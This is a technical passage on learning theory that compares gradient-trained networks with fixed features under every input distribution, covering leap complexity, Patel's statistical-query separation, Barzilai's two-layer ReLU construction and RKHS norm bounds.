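The difficulty of learning a ridge function φ(w·x) of Gaussian inputs, also called a single-index target, depends on the Hermite expansion of φ. Let s be the degree of the first nonzero term after the constant. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2021) showed that SGD that uses each example once needs about d examples for s = 1 and about d^(s−1) for s ≥ 3, up to logarithmic factors. This exponent depends on the training method. Lee and co-authors (2024) reused examples, which brings powers of the label y into the gradient, and needed only about d examples for any polynomial φ, up to logarithmic factors. Powers of y don't help with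 learning parity, because there y² = 1.

For targets that depend on several projections, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) define the leap, which for ±1 inputs is the largest number of new coordinates that have to be learned at once. They conjecture that ordinary SGD takes time of order d^max(leap, 2), up to logarithms. The product x₁x₂x₃ has leap 3. The sum x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has leap 1, because each term adds one new coordinate and makes the next easier to find. Adding x₁ and x₁x₂ to the product raises our bound on the Barron norm from about 12.5 to about 21 but makes the target easier to learn.

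### Learning under every input distribution

Training also learns some targets faster than is possible with any fixed set of features. Earlier proofs of this advantage all assumed a particular input distribution, such as uniform bits or Gaussian vectors. In *Is the Power of Deep Learning over Linear Models Inherently Distribution Dependent?*, Feldman, Kamath and Srebro (2026) asked whether the advantage remains when the learner must succeed under every distribution.

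The dimension complexity of a class of ±1-valued functions is the smallest p for which a single map from inputs to p features makes every function in the class equal, at every input, to the sign of a linear function of the features. Feldman and colleagues asked whether a class that can be learned efficiently under every distribution must have small dimension complexity, both for learning with statistical queries and for gradient descent on a neural network.

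Patel (2026) answered no for statistical queries in *A Separation Between Distribution-Free SQ Learning and Dimension Complexity*. The example divides d = m³ bits into m blocks of m² bits. Each block has a condition that requires some of its bits to be 1 and others to be 0. The label is +1 if at least one of the m conditions holds, and −1 otherwise. A theorem of Razborov and Sherstov implies that the dimension complexity of this class is at least 2^(cm) for some constant c > 0.

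In Barron norm, however, these targets are cheap. If Vᵢ(x) is the number of requirements that x violates in block i, then σ(1 − Vᵢ(x)) is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The network

−1 + 2 Σᵢ σ(1 − Vᵢ(x))

therefore has the correct sign at every input. Each neuron has length at most m², so the norm is at most 2m³ + 1 = 2d + 1.

Patel's learner works on one block at a time. If the two labels are about equally common, some block's condition holds on at least 1/(3m) of the inputs, and predicting with that condition alone is about 1/(5m) more accurate than guessing. A known algorithm finds a nearly optimal condition on N bits in time about 2^(N^(1/3)), ignoring logarithms in the exponent. With N = m², the time is about 2^(m^(2/3)). Boosting, which combines many weak predictors, then reduces the error.

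#### How the network learns the class

In October 2026 Barzilai answered the neural-network half by training a two-layer ReLU network on the same class. Each neuron sees the bits of one block and their negations. Training has two stages:

1. Take one gradient step on the hidden layer, using only the sign of each derivative. While computing the gradient, add independent random noise to every bias for every example.
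2. Freeze the hidden layer and train the output weights by SGD, which is a convex problem.

By chance, the noise in stage 1 makes some neurons active on only a few examples, all with label +1. For such a neuron, the sign step adds 1 to the weight of every input that is on in at least one of those examples, and leaves the other weights unchanged. Apart from small random terms, the neuron then counts how many of the other inputs are on in a new example.

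Suppose the few examples all satisfy the block's condition. Any input that would violate the condition is off in all of them, so it is among the inputs that the neuron counts. Barzilai proves that combinations of many such counters can approximate the condition under any input distribution. Let r be the largest count that the approximation has to handle. Finding suitable examples by chance contributes about m²/r to the logarithm of the width, and the approximation contributes about √r. The two are equal at r = m^(4/3), where both are m^(2/3). The number of parameters times the number of examples, which bounds the training time up to a constant, is at most

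exp(O(m^(2/3) log²(m/ε)))

for an expected error of ε. The exponent grows more slowly than the cm in the lower bound. If R is the time allowed, the required number of fixed features is at least R raised to a power of order (log R)^(1/3), for suitable m and large enough R.

This proof relies on the block architecture. If every neuron took all m³ bits as input, the same balancing would give an exponent of order (m³)^(1/3) = m, and the upper bound would no longer improve on the lower bound. The architecture therefore encodes useful information about which bits belong together, though the lower bound also covers fixed features designed with that information.

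The separation is asymptotic. Ignoring constants, m^(2/3) log²(m/ε) drops below m only when m reaches about 10⁸ for ε = 0.1, which corresponds to about 10²⁴ input bits. The training time also grows faster than any polynomial in d. The training proof needs an enormously wider network than the one written above, which has one neuron per block.

Barzilai's theorem settles the question as Feldman and colleagues posed it for natural gradient methods in general. In *VALG*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) state a more specific version for a fully connected ReLU network trained by SGD. They propose that the dimension complexity is at most a constant times the number of parameters times the number of steps. Barzilai's network isn't fully connected, and whether SGD without the injected noise gives a comparable separation remains open.

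VALG, an AI system for research in learning theory, proved a special case in which training has no advantage, for two-layer networks without biases, ±1 inputs and targets with f(−x) = −f(x). Since σ(u) − σ(−u) = u, the odd part of such a network is linear. If SGD learns every target in the class with expected error below 1/(2(d + 1)) under every distribution, then every target is the sign of a linear function of the original inputs.

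#### Feature dimension and the RKHS norm

Barzilai's lower bound is on the number of features and doesn't involve an RKHS norm. Many kernels, including the arc-cosine kernel, have infinitely many features, so a large dimension complexity doesn't by itself rule them out.

Suppose a kernel with k(x, x) ≤ 1 represents every target in the class by a function of RKHS norm at most Q whose output has the correct sign and absolute value at least 1 at all 2^d inputs. A random projection can then reduce the number of features to order Q²d without changing any sign. That number must be at least 2^(cm), so Q must grow exponentially in m for every such kernel, while the Barron norm of these targets is at most 2d + 1.

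A kernel may need far fewer features if it only has to be accurate on most inputs. *The Power of Random Features and the Limits of Distribution-Free Gradient Descent* proves that if mini-batch SGD learns a class under every distribution, then with high probability a combination of random features approximates the target, and the number of features is polynomial in the resources used for training and the numerical precision. It also relates the size of such approximations polynomially to the difficulty of learning with statistical queries. Patel's class has a statistical-query learner of complexity about 2^(m^(2/3)), which suggests that random features can approximate its functions with size polynomial in that number. The proof that learned features do better covers only fixed features that must represent every target exactly at every input.
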